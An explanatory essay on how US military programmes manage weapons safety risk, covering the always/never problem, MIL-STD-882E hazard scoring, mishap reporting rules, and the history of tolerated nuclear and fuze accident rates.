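# How militaries manage safety risk in weapons development and what accident rates they tolerate

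## What counts as a weapons accident and who answers for it

Armed forces need a weapon that always works when someone with the authority orders its use and never goes off otherwise. Weapons safety is the work of meeting the second requirement without giving up the first. It covers a weapon's whole life, from design through trials, storage, transport and use to dismantling, and it protects bystanders as well as the people who handle the weapon. Most of the public evidence on how militaries manage it is American or British.

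The political scientist Peter Feaver called this pair of demands the always/never problem, with nuclear weapons in mind. Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, argued in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* that American leaders had in effect asked their nuclear commands for the impossible. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, traces the problem to the hardware. Any part engineers add to prevent an accidental detonation can itself break and leave the weapon a dud.

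Consider an invented example in which a single switch stands between a battery and a detonator. The switch fails to close once in every 100 times the crew gives the order, and it closes by mistake in one crash in 1,000. If a second, identical switch is added in series, current flows only when both close. If the switches fail independently, the chance of an accidental firing in a crash drops from one in 1,000 to one in a million. But the chance that both close on command is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01 per cent, so the share of duds nearly doubles, from 1 per cent to 1.99 per cent. In general, if each switch has a chance $q$ of failing to close on command and a chance $p$ of closing by mistake, then $n$ switches in series give a dud with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, which is roughly $nq$, and an accident with probability $p^n$.

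Engineers can partly get round this by wiring four switches as two parallel branches of two. That would bring duds down to about 0.04 per cent and accidental firings to about two in a million, both better than with a single switch. But it adds weight, bulk, expense and complexity. The calculation also assumes that the switches fail independently, which they may not do in a real crash. Weaver describes safety switches in early American bombs that ran on a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, which loose or shorted wires could also supply. One short circuit might close every switch of that kind at once.

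In the late 1950s Sandia's engineers wanted to fit ballistic missile warheads with devices that would close a circuit only when they sensed the conditions of flight, but the Army objected that another switch would reduce reliability. Weaver reports that even in the 1970s and 1980s the military and Congress routinely took years, sometimes decades, to approve and fund improvements that designers thought urgent. This is the designers' side of the story, and the Army was arithmetically correct that another switch reduces reliability, because it adds a part that can fail.

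### Hazard, mishap and risk

American weapons programmes take their safety terms from the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, illness or damage. Frayed insulation on a wire beside an arming switch is a hazard. A *mishap* is the event itself, such as a bomb firing on its rack. *Risk* combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. A hazard can remain in a weapon for thirty years without causing a mishap, and safety engineers try to find it before it does.

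*System safety* is the engineering and management work of reaching acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost". The definition therefore contains the always/never conflict. The department defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, a standard no loaded weapon can meet. The practical aim is therefore acceptable risk, which means risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further measures. This definition sets no numerical limit, so whether a risk is acceptable depends a good deal on who has the authority to accept it.

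*Residual risk* is the risk left after all chosen safety measures are in place. According to Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing on the standard's definitions, the department dropped the term from the standard because the old concept required an official to accept the risk only once. The old concept also encouraged programmes to "close" a hazard and stop looking for ways to reduce it. Since March 2007, department policy has required officials to accept the risk before any exposure of people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, including in trials. Programmes now record an initial risk, a target risk, and an "event risk" for each test or fielding of a particular configuration. Residual risk is still a convenient name for the risk an official accepts.

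### Which accidents the official figures leave out

A second document, the Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), sets the rules for counting accidents. It defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness or property damage. The department excludes mishaps covered by a list of 21 exemptions and sorts the rest into classes. Class A, the most serious, covers mishaps that cause a death, a permanent total disability, the destruction of an aircraft or, under the current threshold, at least $2.5 million in damage. The loss of a small drone does not by itself qualify.

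The military's accident figures include the crash of an aircraft that a military crew is testing, but not damage that the testers intended or expected, such as a missile fired to destruction. The crash of a factory-new aircraft before it has passed its acceptance flight is a contractor's mishap. The department exempts contractor mishaps in which the employee was not under the direct supervision of department personnel, so the military's figures can omit an explosion at a private munitions plant that kills only the plant's workers.

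The department defines training accidents as those in exercises away from combat. It includes cases in which a soldier collapses from natural causes within an hour after training, if the training could have contributed. Routine operation covers flying, sailing, driving, storage and maintenance. In this category, the department counts the inadvertent launch or release of a munition, as well as accidents in which explosives were present but nothing exploded.

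The Department of the Navy (2018) tells its units to report accidents in a war zone unless they result from direct enemy action. This exemption also covers manoeuvres against a *perceived* threat. If a helicopter crew flies into a power line while dodging a missile that nobody fired, the figures may not include the accident. They do include friendly fire, in which forces engaging an enemy, or what they take to be an enemy, mistakenly kill or wound people on their own side or damage their own side's equipment. Units must report friendly fire within 48 hours.

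That definition covers troops, officials, contractors and aid workers who accompany the force, but not the people who live where the fighting is. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, describes how the department began to consider them in weapons design in September 2023, when it added a definition of civilian harm to MIL-STD-882E and listed reducing that harm among the requirements a programme may have to meet. The plan behind the change suggested features such as a way to abort a weapon after launch, and called for a separate system for reporting and investigating civilian harm in operations.

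Other gaps matter more for judging how safe weapons are. The department exempts mishaps that destroy or seriously damage a nuclear weapon and threaten national security, life or property. A separate definition of nuclear weapon accidents, which Weaver quotes, includes a lost or burning weapon even if nobody is hurt. The department also leaves near misses, events that would have caused harm under slightly different circumstances, to each service's own guidance. Near misses provide most of the evidence about the safety of weapons whose worst accident has never happened.

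The remaining gap concerns weapons that fail to work. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence system had failed to intercept it because a timing error in the software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) treats this as a military accident, which seems right. But under the department's present rules, the exemption for enemy action would presumably apply, because an enemy missile caused the deaths. Mishap figures mostly record failures of the "never" demand, because deaths that result when a weapon fails the "always" demand in battle are counted as combat losses.

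### Who does what

Responsibility for a new American weapon begins with the programme manager, the government official who has to develop, produce and sustain it. The Department of Defense holds the manager accountable for credible reports on cost, schedule and performance. The manager also decides, with the contractor, how the programme will manage hazards, and sets the target risk. The engineers, many of them the contractor's employees, search the design for hazards and enter each one in a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can read.

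A safety board from outside the programme then reviews their work. For US Navy munitions, this is the Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. The services must notify a department-wide Explosives Safety Board within 24 hours of a serious explosives accident, and that board supports the investigation.

The user's representative speaks for the people who will be near the weapon. In a trial, this is the command responsible for the personnel exposed to the risk. The representative must be at a level equivalent to that of the official who accepts the risk, and must formally agree before that official accepts a risk at either of the two highest levels, "serious" and "high". According to Rodriguez, the programme manager accepts low and medium risks, more senior officials accept greater ones, and the head of acquisition for the service accepts those at the highest level. These officials all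 belong to the organisation whose job is to deliver the weapon, and the user's representative acts as a check on their decisions.

Once the weapon is in service, commanders decide how their forces use it. A combatant commander, who leads American forces in a region or for a particular function, must also endorse the services' safety investigations of the more serious mishaps in that command. The department uses "endorse" to mean proposing additions, deletions or changes to the causes or recommendations. For friendly fire, the combatant commander also convenes the legal investigation.

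The department keeps safety and legal investigations separate, and nobody may work on both for the same mishap. Safety investigators work only to prevent the next mishap. They can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the department may not use what they learn in confidence to discipline anyone. Legal investigators collect evidence for lawsuits, disciplinary action and public release, without access to the confidential testimony. If the weapon system itself played a part in a serious mishap, the programme office has to analyse the hazards that contributed. That work returns to the programme manager, whose own earlier analysis may have missed those hazards.

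### Normal accidents and high reliability

Two schools of thought disagree about whether all these people can prevent serious accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who founded normal accident theory in the 1980s, argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts interact in ways that no designer planned and no operator can quickly understand, and tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. Ding's example is a false alarm in 1979, when training data entered the American missile-warning computers at the same time as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. The United States began preparing to retaliate against a Soviet attack that did not exist.

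Perrow argues that better management cannot fix this, because tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tightly coupled systems need central control because small faults escalate fast, but complex systems need decisions to be made by the people on the spot, because only they understand what is going on.

High reliability theorists reply that some organisations manage both. They point to the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines, which have excellent safety records despite operating complicated and dangerous machinery. In these organisations, authority moves between the centre and the front line as the situation demands. Senior people defer to whoever has the expertise, experienced operators may bypass some procedures, and everyone studies failures closely.

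High reliability theorists think a second switch can prevent an accidental firing when the first fails, so long as crews test both and report it when one sticks. Normal accident theorists expect less benefit, because a second switch adds connections that can fail in new ways and can hide a fault in the first, since the weapon still seems safe. People may also take more risks because they have a backup. Accidental firings fall to one in a million only if the two switches fail independently, and high reliability theorists trust a disciplined organisation to keep them independent. Perrow argues that each further device brings a smaller gain, and that at some point adding another makes the weapon less safe.

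Neither theory is easy to refute. Supporters of one can attribute a long record without accidents to skill, while supporters of the other can attribute it to luck. After a disaster, the first group can always say that the organisation had stopped being reliable. Researchers also chose the carriers and submarines partly because their records were good.

Ding argues that both schools start too late, when the weapon is already in service. In the Dhahran case, technical specialists knew about the timing error and had written a correction, but they did not rush to release it because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. The cause was well understood, so this was hardly a normal accident in Perrow's sense, and Ding argues that a better culture in the Army would not have prevented it either. The fault lay in the distance between the soldiers and the company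 that wrote their software. Ding limits the argument mainly to software, since hardware fails in more predictable ways. But he also cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage. If that is roughly right, programme managers and contractors settle most of a weapon's risk years before any crew uses it.

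## Setting the accident rate that will be tolerated

One of the earliest decisions is what accident rate to tolerate. The general American safety standard leaves this to whoever accepts the risk, but the US military has set numerical limits for nuclear weapons, fuzes and people near test ranges. It based its first nuclear limits on the country's record of natural disasters.

### The disaster rate

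In June 1955 the US Army's Office of Special Weapons Development completed *Acceptable Military Risks from Accidental Detonation of Atomic Weapons*. No public copy seems to exist, according to a post by the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman for the Federation of American Scientists. The study's argument survives in *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), a report from the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the joint-service agency that handled nuclear weapons. A "premature" is an explosion before anyone has properly armed the weapon and ordered it to fire. The 1957 report used the Army's study because a search for a logical basis for a limit had found nothing else.

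The Army's analysts started with the major catastrophes that the United States had suffered in the previous 50 years. For each one, they calculated an equivalent yield, the size of nuclear explosion that would have killed as many people or destroyed as much property. They then plotted how often disasters of each size had occurred. They reasoned that since the nation had survived these disasters, it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate.

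They set the wartime limit at roughly the disaster rate and the peacetime limit at about a tenth of it. In the table below, a kiloton is the explosive force of 1,000 tons of TNT and a megaton is 1,000 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

| Yield of the weapon | Peacetime limit, explosions per year | Wartime limit, explosions per year (approximate) | Chance of no explosion in ten peacetime years |
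|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9999 |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.9995 |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 1 in 12 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 0.61 |

Later accounts, including Weaver's, usually reduce the table to two figures, 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. The table's peacetime limits add up to 0.06 accidental nuclear explosions a year, or about one every 17 years. Most of these would be smaller than a kiloton, but the table also allows about one explosion of a kiloton or more per century.

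Fifty years of records is too short a span to support the figures at the top of this table. If the wartime column is the disaster rate, a catastrophe equivalent to more than 10 megatons happens about once in 10,000 years. The analysts must have reached that figure by extrapolating their curve far past the disasters on their list.

### From a national rate to a single weapon

A designer cannot build to a national rate, so the 1957 analyst converted it into a limit for each weapon:

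$$P = \frac{a \times n}{N}$$

$a$ is the tolerated number of accidents per year for weapons of a given yield, $n$ is the number of years a weapon spends in stock, and $N$ is the number of such weapons. Censors removed the stockpile figures before releasing the report. Suppose the country has 2,000 weapons of 1 to 10 megatons, an invented figure, and keeps each for ten years, as the analyst assumed. The limit on each weapon's lifetime accident risk is then 0.00005 × 10 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 4 million. For 2,000 weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons, it is 1 in 25,000. Doubling the stockpile halves the risk allowed for each weapon.

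The analyst then calculated how likely it was that no accident would happen under these limits. If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate of $a$ per year, the chance of none in $n$ years is $e^{-an}$. At 8 in 1,000 a year for ten years, that is $e^{-0.08}$, or 0.92. For weapons below a kiloton it was only about 0.6, which the analyst judged too low. The report therefore recommended a stricter design goal, that every weapon have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of an accident over its life in stock, from all causes, including human error and sabotage.

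If meeting that goal made a weapon "militarily unusable", looser ceilings would apply. A weapon in storage would keep the limit of 1 in 10 million, or 1 in 100,000 if its yield was below a kiloton. A weapon ready for use, for example on an aircraft waiting for orders, could carry a risk of 1 in 50,000, or 1 in 10,000 if its yield was below 10 kilotons. The analyst started from the wartime rates to set these peacetime ceilings, arguing that a country that wants to be able to retaliate has to accept some risk.

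Under the recommended ceiling, the analyst calculated a 0.78 chance that no ready weapon of 1 to 10 kilotons would explode by accident in ten years, assuming that a tenth of the stockpile stood ready. That left roughly a one-in-five chance of an accidental nuclear explosion per decade from that class alone. Weaver's summary gives a higher figure, a 100 per cent chance per decade for an atomic bomb loaded on an aircraft. That appears to be the result for the smallest weapons before the analyst tightened their limit.

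### What the analyst doubted, and what Hellman did

The analyst called the Army's figures "debatable", and the command that issued the 1957 report did so to stimulate ideas, without approving its conclusions. The analyst doubted the comparison with natural disasters because converting them into kilotons left out the public's reaction. People see an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas after a nuclear accident they would probably blame the military and its scientists, and the political pressure could curtail weapons programmes. The analyst also feared that someone might mistake a nuclear accident for an attack and retaliate, a risk that natural disasters don't pose.

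The only available estimates came from Sandia and covered random component failure, not human error. The analyst guessed that human error was about ten times as likely to cause a premature explosion, so he or she allotted component failure a tenth of the total limit. The report says that nobody knew enough to quantify human error. The military's requirements at the time excluded human error, so designers worked to a limit that covered only what was probably the smaller part of the risk.

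Reliability had the most influence on the final numbers. In conditions other than storage, most weapons carried a higher risk than the peacetime rates allowed. The analyst thought designers would have to meet those rates if safety were the main criterion, but that extreme safety measures would make the weapons less reliable. The analyst also doubted that the services would accept any further loss of reliability. Because of this always/never problem, the analyst adopted the looser wartime figures as the tolerated accident rate for weapons that had to be ready.

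In *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, Hellman finds the work sloppy even if natural disasters do show what level of risk is acceptable, a premise he does not commit himself to. The area an explosion destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its yield, so each tenfold drop in yield should raise the tolerated rate by a factor of $10^{2/3}$, or 4.64. The table roughly follows this rule, but by the bottom row its figure is more than twice what the rule gives.

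Hellman then tests the top row. Natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year. If accidental explosions are allowed to kill the same number on average, and the largest bombs are allowed to explode once in 100,000 years, each explosion would have to kill 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time. Hellman calls this ridiculous. But he assumes the peacetime limits correspond to the full disaster death rate, while the 1957 report puts them at about a tenth of it. That correction reduces the implied toll to 5 million, which is still high for one accident but not absurd for a bomb of more than 10 megatons near a large city.

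His objection to the ten-year period is stronger. Ten years was the assumed life of one weapon, but a country replaces its old weapons, so the risk continues. At 8 in 1,000 a year, the chance of no accident falls from 0.92 over ten years to 0.67 over fifty.

Hellman also applied the disaster rule to the failure of nuclear deterrence. By that rule, a war that killed 100 million Americans would be tolerable once in 200,000 years. When he asks people how long deterrence will last, most say about a hundred years. If they are even roughly right, accidental explosions within the Army's limits were a small part of the danger from nuclear weapons.

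### The criteria since 1968

By 1967 a typical requirement for a warhead allowed a 1-in-a-million chance of premature nuclear detonation from component failure during storage, transport and handling. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee through which the Department of Defense dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed that the requirement didn't specify whether this figure applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

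*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how Walske and Sandia's engineers settled what the figure of 1 in a million meant. If it applied to each of the country's roughly 10,000 weapons, the national risk was 1 in 100, which no official could defend politically. The engineers explained that they had meant 1 in a million for each weapon involved in an accident. Walske wanted a separate figure for everyday conditions, and they arrived at 1 in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. Across 10,000 weapons, that is 1 in 100,000, which Stevens calls probably acceptable.

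Walske issued the standard in March 1968 and told the commission that he expected it to add nothing to the time or cost of development. The limits remain in force, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets them out in three rules. In normal conditions, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash, a fire or a lightning strike, it must not exceed 1 in a million per accident. Under the one-point rule, if a crash or another event sets off the weapon's conventional explosive at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT must not exceed 1 in a million. Designers meet the rules mainly with barriers and switches that fail safe.

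Walske's letter distinguishes normal from abnormal conditions by reliability. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces the letter's text for bombs, which defines conditions as normal if the weapon must be as reliable after them as before, and as abnormal if the military does not expect it to stay fully reliable. Once the crew sends the pre-arm signal, the letter allows up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a premature detonation that endangers the aircraft, which is a million times the lifetime limit in normal conditions. The military was already using the 1 in 1,000 figure for bombs in the 1950s.

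The accident limit does not account for how often accidents happen. If 30 weapons went through crashes or fires in a decade, each just meeting the limit, the chance of a nuclear detonation would be about 30 in a million. That is three times the risk that Walske's arithmetic allowed for the whole stockpile in everyday conditions. The military can lower the risk by making the weapons safer or by flying them less.

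### Where one in a million came from

The figure was already in use for conventional munitions before Sandia's engineers adopted it. The main concern there is the fuze, the device that arms a shell or bomb and sets it off. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an edition of the American fuze standard, allows one safety failure in a million fuzes before the intended arming sequence begins. The limit is looser once a gun has fired, when one fuze in 10,000 may arm before the shell leaves the barrel. The current edition is the US Military's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017).

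Gladstone (2003), in *The One-in-One-Million Design Safety Requirement Revisited*, traces the fuze limit to a 1965 meeting at Picatinny Arsenal, the US Army's munitions centre in New Jersey. According to the minutes, the right objective was "a reasonably good chance that no deaths would occur" in firing the whole stockpile of an item. The participants were reviewing a rule that required two independent safety features in every fuze. If each feature failed once in 2,500 times, they noted, the pair would still meet a rate of one failure in 5 million. (The exact product is one in 6.25 million.)

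If one shell in 5 million has a safety failure, the chance of firing a stockpile of a million shells without a failure is 82 per cent. At a rate of one in a million, the chance falls to 37 per cent. The looser rate, which became the standard, therefore meets the stated objective only if the stockpile is smaller or most failures hurt nobody.

Gladstone, who worked at Canada's defence headquarters, points out that even a limit of one in a million is far below the risks people run in ordinary and military life. He puts the chance of dying in a traffic accident at about 1 in 10,000 a year. His explanation is that soldiers accept the risk of being shot at but not of being hurt by their own weapons.

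The one-in-a-million figure passed from munitions into general safety standards, apparently with little argument. According to McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, a committee chose it as the boundary of the lowest probability level in the US system safety standard because it came from the munitions world and because it "seemed unapproachable", as in the phrase "not one in a million".

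Missile ranges also use this figure to protect people who live nearby, but for different reasons. The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023) covers rockets, missiles, artillery and space launches, but not aircraft or drones. Under these standards, the public should face no more risk than it already does from comparable involuntary activities, meaning hazardous human activities that the government regulates and that are vital to the country. For people essential to the mission, the standards compare the risk with that of other high-risk occupations.

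A member of the public may face at most a 1-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty in any one mission, and an essential worker may face ten times that. For the public as a whole, the limit is 0.0001 expected casualties per mission. If 1,000 residents each faced the maximum individual risk, the expected number would be 0.001, ten times the collective limit, so near a town the collective limit is the stricter one. The council also advises ranges to stay below 0.003 expected public casualties a year, a total that 30 missions at the full limit would reach. The standard is advisory, and a range commander may exceed the limits for an important mission but must document the decision.

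The Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-516B*, an older edition of its airworthiness handbook, sets no common accident rate for aircraft. It describes its criteria as qualitative and leaves the office responsible for each aircraft to define "acceptable", so a fighter and a transport aircraft can have quite different tolerated loss rates.

| What the limit covers | Limit | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
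| Nuclear detonation, normal conditions | 1 in 1 billion | Per weapon lifetime | Department of Defense |
| Nuclear detonation, abnormal conditions | 1 in 1 million | Per weapon, per accident | Department of Defense |
| Nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT | 1 in 1 million | Per one-point detonation of the explosive | Department of Defense |
| Premature detonation that endangers the aircraft | 1 in 1,000 | Per bomb, after the pre-arm signal | Ullrich |
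| Fuze arming or firing before the arming sequence | 1 in 1 million | Per fuze | *MIL-STD-1316E* |
| Fuze arming before the shell leaves the barrel | 1 in 10,000 | Per fuze | *MIL-STD-1316E* |
| Casualty risk to one member of the public near a range | 1 in 1 million | Per person, per mission | Range Commanders Council |
| Casualties among the public near a range | 0.0001 expected | Per mission | Range Commanders Council |
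| Loss of a military aircraft | No common number | Defined for each aircraft | Department of Defense |

The unit of an accident rate matters as much as the number. If one fuze in a million fails, an army that fires a million shells should expect one failure. But if each nuclear weapon accident has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a detonation, and there are three accidents a decade, the expected rate is one detonation in more than 3 million years.

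### Why trials cannot prove the figure

Suppose a safety device fails with probability $p$ in each trial. The chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that $p$ is no higher than one in a million, testers need enough trials that a device at exactly that rate would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.000001)} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

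Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Each trial also has to reproduce the conditions that the limit covers, which for a nuclear weapon means wrecking one in a realistic crash or fire. Real accidents add little evidence, because thirty of them without a detonation would show, at the same level of confidence, only that the risk was below about 1 in 10 per accident.

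Engineers therefore test subsystems separately and multiply their failure rates, as with the two switches in series. Weaver notes that three safety subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 times would together fail once in a billion times. About 3,000 trials without a failure support a rate of one in 1,000, so about 6,000 trials, half on each of two such subsystems, can replace 3 million trials of the whole system. But separate tests cannot show that the subsystems fail independently. If one accident in 100,000 disables both at once, the risk is about 11 in a million rather than one in a million.

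Stevens, who set up Sandia's nuclear safety department in 1968, came to distrust the calculated figures because contractors were presenting probabilities below one in 10 billion for events on which no data could exist. His staff imagined a fairly simple electrical system, an electric stove with switches like those of early nuclear weapons, and tried to list every way it could go wrong. There were too many possible failure paths to work through, even on Sandia's fastest scientific computer. Stevens and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site then agreed not to assign any probabilities in their nuclear safety analyses. They wanted designs whose behaviour in a fire they could predict from physics and demonstrate to a sceptic. The engineers responsible for meeting the one-in-a-million limit thus treated it as a design target, which seems the only sensible way to use it, since nobody can measure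 it.

The other standards make similar allowances. Under *MIL-STD-1316E*, developers calculate a fuze's failure rate and verify it by test and analysis "to the extent practical". The Range Commanders Council acknowledges that the uncertainty in a computed launch risk can span several orders of magnitude, but it lets a range ignore that uncertainty if the computed public risk is below a third of the collective limit. That threefold margin would not cover a hundredfold underestimate, though the council expects the usual methods to overestimate the risk.

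### Choosing the grounds for a limit

A limit based on natural disasters has the advantage that weapons builders cannot adjust it to suit what they have already built. But people who survive a disaster have not agreed to another one, and accidental explosions would add to the danger from floods and earthquakes. The range commanders' comparison with other regulated, man-made risks is better because people hold someone responsible for those too, which partly answers the 1957 analyst's worry about blame. That comparison is harder to apply to nuclear weapons, since few other human activities could destroy a city in one accident.

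Operational need explains why the limits loosen as a weapon gets closer to use. Once a missile is past the danger zone for friendly troops and populations, the 1957 report recommends limiting premature explosions to 1 in 1,000, or to the permitted rate of duds if that is higher. It counts a premature explosion there as just another failure to hit the target. That is reasonable for the missile's owners, but it ignores the danger to people under the flight path. Operational need is a less convincing justification in peacetime, when it led the analyst to accept a one-in-five chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in a decade to keep weapons ready for use.

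Whether a harm gets a numerical limit also depends on what engineers can achieve. The fuze designers at Picatinny could accept a strict limit because two ordinary safety features would meet it. In about 1969 Stevens asked a small group at Sandia what risk of scattering plutonium the public might accept. The group concluded that the goal would have to be too strict for weapon designers to work within, and Sandia did not adopt one. The three nuclear criteria still set no numerical limit on that risk, although scattered plutonium is the harm that accidents have actually caused. When a bomber crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the conventional explosive in two of its bombs went off and spread radioactive material, and the United States had to remove about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

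## Finding hazards, scoring them and signing for the risk that remains

Most hazards in a weapons programme have no fixed numerical limit like those for nuclear detonation. Engineers score each hazard by how bad the accident would be and how likely it is, and the score determines which official has to sign for the risk. American programmes do this under the Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, issued in 2012. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists Change 1, the amended text of September 2023, as the current version. In October 2024 two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, was possible. The department does not appear to have issued one.

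### The eight steps

1. The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards and which safety requirements apply.
2. Engineers look for hazards and enter each one in a tracking system.
3. They score each hazard for severity and probability.
4. They list possible remedies and estimate how far each would reduce the risk.
5. The programme chooses among the remedies and puts them in place.
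6. Engineers confirm, by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection, that the remedies are there and that they work.
7. An official with the necessary authority accepts the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it.
8. The programme office keeps looking for new hazards and revising old scores for as long as the system exists.

In step 2, engineers look for hazards using accident records, experience with similar systems, and what they know about the people who will use the equipment. They can start with a part and ask what would happen if it broke, or start with an accident and ask what combination of failures could cause it. The standard describes ten kinds of analysis, from a rough list drawn up at the concept stage to a study of several systems working together. A contractor has to carry out only those that the contract names, so how thorough the search is depends partly on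 what the government has agreed to pay for.

### Severity, probability and the matrix

For severity, engineers choose the worst category that applies.

| Severity | What the mishap could cause (any one is enough) |
|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
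| 3. Marginal | An injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | An injury or illness that costs no working days, minimal environmental damage, or a loss below $100,000 |

The mandatory text defines the probability levels mostly in words. "Remote", for example, means unlikely but possible in the life of one item. The numbers below come from an optional appendix, although the mandatory text also describes "improbable" as generally less than one in a million. The risk matrix combines the two scores.

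| Probability | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
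| E. Improbable | Below 1 in 1 million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F. Eliminated | Cannot happen | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

A hazard that could kill someone scores at least medium unless the engineers remove it. Training, warnings and protective equipment are not enough to rate a hazard as "eliminated".

The department ranks remedies by how well they work. The best is to choose a design or material that removes the hazard. If that isn't feasible, engineers should change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, then add devices that interrupt it, then add warning systems. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone for a catastrophic or critical hazard. A programme has to reduce risk only as far as cost, schedule and performance allow.

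### One hazard from first score to signature

In an invented example, each of 200 transport aircraft flies 300 hours a year for 20 years. That is 6,000 hours per aircraft and 1.2 million for the fleet. A fuel line runs past a hot exhaust duct. The clamp holding the line can work loose, and the line then rubs through and leaks fuel, starting a fire that destroys the aircraft. Records from an older aircraft with a similar layout suggest one such fire every 200,000 flight hours, or 5 per million hours. The severity is catastrophic and the probability, counted per flight hour, is remote, so the initial risk is serious.

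Moving the line out of the compartment would eliminate the hazard, but the airframe has no room for it elsewhere. The engineers instead fit a double-walled line, which prevents nine in ten leaks. They also add a valve that cuts off the fuel when the pressure drops, which prevents nine in ten of the remaining fires. A cockpit fire warning and regular inspections of the clamp are added too, but the engineers don't count either as reducing the risk. If the line and the valve fail independently, the rate falls to 5 fires per 100 million hours, which is classed as improbable, and the residual risk is medium.

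Engineers would need about 60 million flight hours without a fire to confirm that rate with 95 per cent confidence from flying alone, 50 times as many as the whole fleet will fly in its life. They therefore have to test the line and the valve separately.

The score also depends on what the engineers count.

| Unit | Before the remedies | Score | After the remedies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flight hour | 5 in 1 million | Remote, serious | 5 in 100 million | Improbable, medium |
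| One aircraft over its life | 3 in 100 | Probable, high | 3 in 10,000 | Remote, serious |
| The whole fleet over its life | 6 fires expected | Frequent, high | 0.06 fires expected | Probable, high |

The aircraft are equally safe in all three rows, but the risk left after the remedies can be rated medium, serious or high, depending on how the programme counts. The department lets programmes count by flight hour, missile firing, year of service, item or fleet, as long as they record the definitions they use. An official who signs for a fleet probably ought to see the fleet figure, because it gives the number of aircraft the country should expect to lose. But counting by fleet would send too many risks to the most senior officials. For this fire to be improbable across the fleet, its rate would have to fall below about one in a trillion flight hours, and few potentially fatal hazards could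 meet that rate.

### Scoring software by control and scrutiny

Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of similar valves, but new software is usually written for one application and has no such records. A fault in its logic will also recur whenever the same conditions do. For software, the department therefore replaces probability with a measure of how much control the software has. It combines this measure with severity to get a criticality index, which determines how thoroughly the programme must check the software.

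| How much control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hardware, and nothing can reliably intervene in time to prevent a mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant and fault-tolerant: a person or another device must complete the command, and there are several independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
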